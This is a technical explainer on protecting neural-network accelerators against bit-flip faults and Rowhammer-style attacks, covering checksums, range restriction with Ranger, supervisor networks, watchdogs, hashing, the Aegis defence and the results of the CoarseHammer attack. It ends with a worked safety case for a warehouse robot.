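The most direct check on arithmetic is to do it again. Two copies of a calculation can reveal a disagreement, and three can settle it by majority vote. If each copy independently goes wrong with probability p, the chance that at least two do is about

3p²

If each of three copies independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is about three in a trillion. Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026) say in *ESupNNet* that triplication adds more than twice the original hardware.

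In a vehicle, time may be the tighter constraint. Chen and colleagues, who developed Ranger, allow 33 milliseconds per camera frame and cite an object detector that takes 25.5. That leaves 7.5 milliseconds for any protection, less than 30 per cent of the detector's running time. Running the detector twice on the same processor would take 51 milliseconds, which is too long.

The formula also depends on the copies failing independently. As with *DeepDyve*'s second run, copies that share a corrupted weight or a defective multiplier may all give the same wrong answer. Separate accelerators, each with its own memory, avoid both problems, and Kučerák and colleagues recommend them where a device must catch even small losses of accuracy.

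Repeating only the vulnerable parts of a network's calculation takes less computation than repeating all of it. Ranger cannot protect a network's last layer, but in the image classifier VGG-16 that layer accounts for only 0.0047 per cent of the values where a fault could strike, so calculating it twice adds almost no computation. In *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) also let the choice of what to protect depend on the image. They train a small network to predict which images and layers a fault would harm more than average, and apply strict checks only to those. This reduced the extra computation by an average of 42 per cent compared with always protecting the same layers. The predictor was right more than 95 per cent of the time, but a vulnerable image that it wrongly rates as safe gets the weaker protection.

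### Checksums on matrix products

Most of a network's work is multiplying matrices, and there is a much cheaper check for this than doing it twice. Take a matrix of weights W and a matrix of activations X:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| W, row 1 | 1 | 2 |
| W, row 2 | 3 | 4 |
| X, row 1 | 5 | 6 |
| X, row 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Product, row 1 | 19 | 22 |
| Product, row 2 | 43 | 50 |

The columns of W add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying these sums by X gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72. The columns of the product must have the same totals, and they do: 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72.

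If a flipped bit turns the 22 into 86, the second column adds up to 136 instead of 72, so the chip detects an error in that column. A similar check on the rows gives expected totals of 41 and 93, but the first row now adds up to 105. The error must therefore be where the first row and second column meet. Both totals are too high by 64, so subtracting 64 from 86 restores the 22.

Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, and checking the columns adds about n², or 0.4 per cent when n = 256.

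The check can miss errors that cancel out. If one number in a column is 64 too high and another is 64 too low, the column total is still right, although the row totals would reveal the problem. Corrupted weights are a more serious problem. If the first weight changes from 1 to 65 before the chip adds up the columns of W, the first column of the product becomes 339 and 43, which add up to 382. The expected total also becomes 68 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 382, so the check passes. To catch this error, the designer has to calculate the sums of the weights in advance and store them separately. The expected total would then be 62, which doesn't match the actual total of 382.

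The usual version of this method repeats a calculation after every mismatch, even a harmless one. *ReaLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical version for language models. Its circuit ignores small mismatches and repeats the multiplication only if there are too many large ones. The limits are stricter for parts of the model that feed directly into a normalization layer, because one very large error there distorts the average that the layer uses to rescale all the other values.

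Xie and colleagues simulated a chip that runs at a lower voltage than normal to save energy, which causes some calculation errors. In one part of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, these errors raised perplexity, which increases as a model gets worse at predicting text, by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with a protective circuit. The circuit added 1.42 per cent to the chip's area and 1.79 per cent to its power use. Compared with earlier methods, it saved about 23 per cent of the energy in that part of the model, but only about 3 per cent in the most sensitive parts.

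The increase of 0.29 is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers set the limits to allow about 0.3. It is also an average over a large body of text, which is little evidence of whether a robot will ever receive one disastrous instruction. The circuit covers multiplication of two matrices, but a model that answers one user at a time generates its answer mostly by multiplying a matrix by a single column of numbers, typically in other hardware. The researchers also left permanent defects out of the tests because they considered them fairly easy to detect, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's and Google's experience.

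### Limiting the size of values

In 2017, Li and colleagues built a detector that looked for activations outside each layer's normal range. It caught 92.5 per cent of the faults that would have corrupted the output. But when a detector finds a fault, the computer has to recalculate the frame.

Ranger, from 2020, corrects the value instead. It first runs the network on about a fifth of its training images and records the largest activation in each layer. When the network is in use, Ranger reduces any activation above its layer's limit to that limit. Suppose the limit in the truck example is 8. When the activation of 0.5 becomes 32,768, Ranger reduces it to 8, so it adds 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 to the score for "bird" instead of 9,830. The total for "bird" is then 3.45, and "truck" still scores higher, at 4.1.

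The limit must be below about 10.2 to save this prediction. With a limit of 11, "bird" would reach 4.35 and win, even though an activation of 11 would be normal for that layer.

Chen and colleagues found that limiting only the activation functions was not enough. In one of their examples, a pooling layer should output 2, but a fault makes it output 1,026. The next activation function has a limit of 1,000, which barely reduces the error. Since pooling cannot produce anything larger than its inputs, Ranger also applies the previous layer's limit of 10 to the pooling layer.

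Tests of Ranger covered eight networks that used a 32-bit fixed-point format. In six image classifiers, the share of faults that changed the label fell from an average of 14.92 per cent to 0.44 per cent, a 34-fold improvement. Of two networks that steer a car, one improved 50-fold and the other only about 3-fold, because its last step turns small errors into large changes of angle. Ranger did not reduce accuracy when there were no faults. It increased the number of calculations by about 0.5 per cent and the measured running time by 2.4 per cent, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds.

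These figures are for single flips that struck anywhere except the last layer. Ranger cannot help if the flip hits the weight of 0.3 in the truck example, because the score for "bird" becomes enormous after the last limit. In Esposito and colleagues' tests with a stuck bit in the arithmetic units, Ranger made one network considerably worse.

#### Why it does not stop CoarseHammer

Abumandour and colleagues added Ranger to six convolutional networks, five for images and one for spoken commands, and repeated their CoarseHammer attack with the same bit flips. The attack's success rate did not change on any of the networks.

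This is partly because these networks use 8-bit activations, which already have a smallest and largest possible value. In 91 per cent of the layers, Ranger's limits were the same as those of the 8-bit format, so adding Ranger there changed nothing.

The location of the flips also matters. When a particle corrupts one activation, the limit reduces an enormous error to a moderate one among thousands of correct values. CoarseHammer corrupts biases, so a flip in a high bit can push a whole channel to the limit for every input. Clamping leaves the channel there, and the next layer receives a grid of identical maximum values instead of a useful pattern.

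The researchers also tried stricter limits, setting a separate limit for each channel after every operation. The attack still succeeded in at least 96.8 per cent of runs on five networks. On ResNet-50, its success rate fell from 89.8 to 66.5 per cent.

### Changing the training or the circuit

Fault-aware training exposes a network to errors during training in the hope that it will learn to work around them. In *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead*, Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier this way, using blocks of wrong values like those from neutron-beam tests. They reduced wrong predictions caused by faults from 37.5 to 3.7 per cent on photographs in ten categories. Training took 70 minutes instead of 50, and the finished network ran as fast as before.

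Training with added faults accounts for only part of the improvement. The researchers also replaced ReLU with ReLU6, which caps values at 6, and this alone clearly improved the results. Adding faults to the training then helped very little until they moved ReLU6 in front of the normalization layers, because the huge artificial errors had distorted the averages that those layers learn. With 100 categories instead of ten, the complete method reduced wrong predictions only about threefold in tests that corrupted whole groups of parallel calculations. An engineer who already has a tested network may also be reluctant to retrain it, because the new version needs testing from the beginning.

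Chip designers can instead harden selected circuits, for example by building three copies of a storage cell with a vote between them. *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator* (2024) shows that the most sensitive circuits are not always the best ones to harden. In the accelerator it examines, faults in the registers that process the final results were especially likely to reach the output, but there are so few of these registers that hardening them gains little. As an invented example, 1,000 cells that pass on half their faults let fewer faults through in total than 100,000 cells that pass on 2 per cent.

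Hardening can also protect control logic, which most software measures cannot. Xue and colleagues cite earlier work in which triplicating an accelerator's address generator and instruction decoder greatly improved its reliability with little extra hardware. Buyers of finished commercial chips don't have this option.

### Checking the answers

A supervisor can monitor a network without changing it. ESupNNet is a small second network that checks whether the main network's scores for all the labels form a normal pattern. In one of Cano-Páez and colleagues' examples, a flipped bit made a classifier mistake a handwritten 5 for a 7. The score for 7 was the highest, but the pattern still looked more like that of a 5. The score for 6 was also high, and a real 7 normally gets its lowest score for 6.

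The supervisor detected between 91.5 and 95.4 per cent of the wrong labels that five image classifiers gave after single bit flips in their weights or biases. It added about 1 per cent or less to the number of parameters. It also worked when many bits were wrong at once, although it was trained only on single flips.

False alarms are the main difficulty. They occurred on 2.6 per cent of correct answers for the best network and 12 per cent for the worst. At 40 frames per second, that would be between one and five alarms a second. The true rate for a healthy network might be lower, since half of those correct answers came from networks with a harmless fault. It might also be higher, since the researchers used only images that the healthy network classifies correctly, and a camera would also supply images that it misclassifies. Real faults are so rare that nearly every alarm would be false.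 Cano-Páez and colleagues suggest reloading the parameters and running the image again after an alarm, but no vehicle could do that every second. The supervisor would be more useful if it acted only on a long run of alarms. It could then catch a corrupted weight but would miss an error that lasts one frame.

#### Watchdogs and reference images

A watchdog is a timer that raises an alarm if the accelerator does not respond in time. In Kučerák and colleagues' pulse tests, it detected every hang of the Neural Compute Stick 2, and switching the power off and on restored the device. Their timer waited 5 seconds, which was acceptable in a laboratory. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel 7.5 metres in that time, so it needs a much shorter limit and should stop as soon as the timer runs out.

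A watchdog cannot detect a device that responds on time but gives wrong answers. For that case, Kučerák and colleagues suggest regularly giving the network a reference image whose correct output is on record. In their data on the harder type of collapse, where the scores looked normal, the damaged network still agreed with the healthy one on about 23 per cent of images. As a rough estimate, one reference image would therefore miss such a collapse about 23 per cent of the time, and three unrelated images would miss it about 1 per cent of the time.

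Small losses of accuracy are much harder to find with reference images. If a fault changes the answer on 5 per cent of images, a test needs 59 reference images to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. Comparing the full scores instead of only the top label would catch more of these faults.

### Checking the stored weights

Another approach is to hash the network's parameters and compare the result with the correct hash. Many devices do this once, when they load the model, but this misses later corruption, such as the collapses that pulses caused while the Neural Compute Stick 2 was idle. That device's owner can't read the weights back to hash them again, so reference images are the practical substitute.

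Even repeated checks fail if they don't cover the values under attack. Abumandour and colleagues describe several published defences that protect only the 8-bit weights, or only the parts of the network that earlier attacks targeted. *RADAR*, for example, guards the top bits of the 8-bit weights. Another defence plants decoy weights to attract an attacker who searches for the most damaging bits. CoarseHammer bypasses these defences by targeting the biases and normalization weights. One earlier defence left these out on the assumption that they were too small for Rowhammer to hit precisely.

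The obvious remedy is to protect those values as well. In the network whose 8-bit weights hold 99.8 per cent of the bits, keeping three copies of everything except those weights and voting between the copies would make the stored model only about 0.4 per cent larger. It would add about 19 per cent to DS-CNN, but that network is tiny. The idea seems sound, but Abumandour and colleagues did not test it, and an attacker who knew about the copies could try to corrupt two of them.

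### Defences against chosen flips

Aegis is designed specifically to defend against attackers. It adds classifiers at several depths in the network, each serving as an exit where the network can give an answer. For each image, the software picks an exit at random. An attacker who corrupts a late layer affects only the exits after it, and cannot know which exit the next image will use.

The defence worked well against the attacks of its time. *Aegis* (2023) reports that one targeted attack succeeded only 2.0 per cent of the time, and that the defence held even against 500 flipped bits. An attack that searched for the most harmful weights needed up to 38 times as many bit flips as it did without the defence.

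Abumandour and colleagues then tested CoarseHammer on ResNet-18 protected by Aegis. Every run still reduced the network's accuracy to chance, after a median of six flips compared with four without Aegis. Most of the biases that CoarseHammer targets in this network are in its first layers, and at least eight of the nine exits depend on those layers, so choosing an exit at random rarely avoids the corrupted data. When the researchers also trained the extra classifiers on CoarseHammer's flips, the attack needed a median of ten flips and still succeeded in 99 per cent of runs.

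Preventing bit flips may be more reliable than tolerating them. Most DDR4 memory has built-in protection that refreshes rows next to heavily used ones, but CoarseHammer got past it on a real server. The newer DDR5 standard includes a counter for each row, which requires new memory chips. Software can also separate programs' data in memory. ZebRAM leaves empty guard rows between rows of data, which can take up to half the memory. Citadel puts each program's data in a separate part of the memory, with an average overhead of 7.2 per cent. Abumandour and colleagues expect either method to stop CoarseHammer and any other Rowhammer attack from one program on another, but neither would stop an attacker with a pulse generator.

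### Choosing protections for a robot that must stop

Suppose the robot from the earlier example, which needs 0.9 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second, has no laser scanner, so the network alone must detect people. A designer might consider these measures:

| Measure | Against chance faults | Against attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ECC on all memory | Repairs single flips and stops the robot after most larger errors | Hinders Rowhammer, but not an intruder who can write to memory normally |
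| Three copies of biases and other high-precision values | Repairs flips in the most sensitive parameters | Forces the attacker to corrupt two copies, but untested |
| Matrix checksums, with the sums of the weights stored in advance | Catches most arithmetic errors and altered weights | Catches altered weights unless the attacker also alters the sums |
| Range restriction | Reduces enormous errors to moderate ones | Little use if the network has 8-bit activations |
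| Watchdog | Stops the robot after a hang | The same, though an attacker may want it to stop |
| Reference images | Catch a collapse of the network | Miss a backdoor that leaves ordinary images alone |
| Repeated hash of every parameter | Catches lasting flips | Catches a backdoor flip too, but not a fault that lasts for one frame |
| Only trusted programs, or separate memory for each | None | Blocks Rowhammer from another program |
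| Locked, shielded case | Little | Hinders pulses, lasers and glitches |

The speed of each check matters as much as its coverage. Suppose the processor can handle 30 images a second and the camera uses 20, which leaves time for five reference images every half second. The reference images should show people, in poor light and partly hidden, because a network that has stopped detecting people would still give the right answer for an empty aisle.

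In the worst case, the network collapses just as a person appears, and the robot drives on blindly for half a second. At 1.5 metres per second it covers 0.75 metres in that time and needs another 0.9 to stop, or 1.65 metres in total. That is enough for a person 2 metres ahead but not for one who steps out from behind a shelf 1 metre away. If the robot slows to 1 metre per second near the shelves, the total falls to

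0.5 + 0.1 + 0.33 = 0.93 metres

and it stops in time. Slowing down costs some productivity, but it protects against every kind of collapse that the reference images reveal, whatever the cause.

These measures do not supply everything needed for a safety case, the documented argument that the robot is safe enough. According to Kučerák and colleagues, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 require a description of how the device fails, an estimate of how often, and protection against any failure that exceeds the permitted rate. Manufacturers of many commercial accelerators publish neither the failure modes nor the rates, so the designer would need to get this data from the manufacturer or from beam tests of the chip. The data should also cover the host computer.

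The designer also has to show how many dangerous faults the measures catch together. Suppose faults that could make the robot miss a person occur at 2,000 FIT, and the robot's computer is allowed to contribute 100. The measures must catch 95 per cent of these faults. If they catch 960 out of 1,000 injected faults, the result is 96 per cent, but the margin of error is 1.2 percentage points, so the true figure could be slightly below 95. The designer also can't just multiply the results of separate tests. Two measures that each miss 10 per cent of faults will together miss 1 per cent only if their misses are independent, and a scheduling fault might escape ECC, range restriction and the hash. The injected faults therefore have to include stuck bits and control errors as well as single bit flips.

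The argument about attacks needs a different form, because attacks have no failure rate to calculate. It has to include the ways an attacker could reach the robot's memory or chip, what blocks each one, and who will review the list when someone publishes a new attack. This review is needed because the robot may work for ten years, and Nvidia's advice to rely on ECC lasted 13 months.
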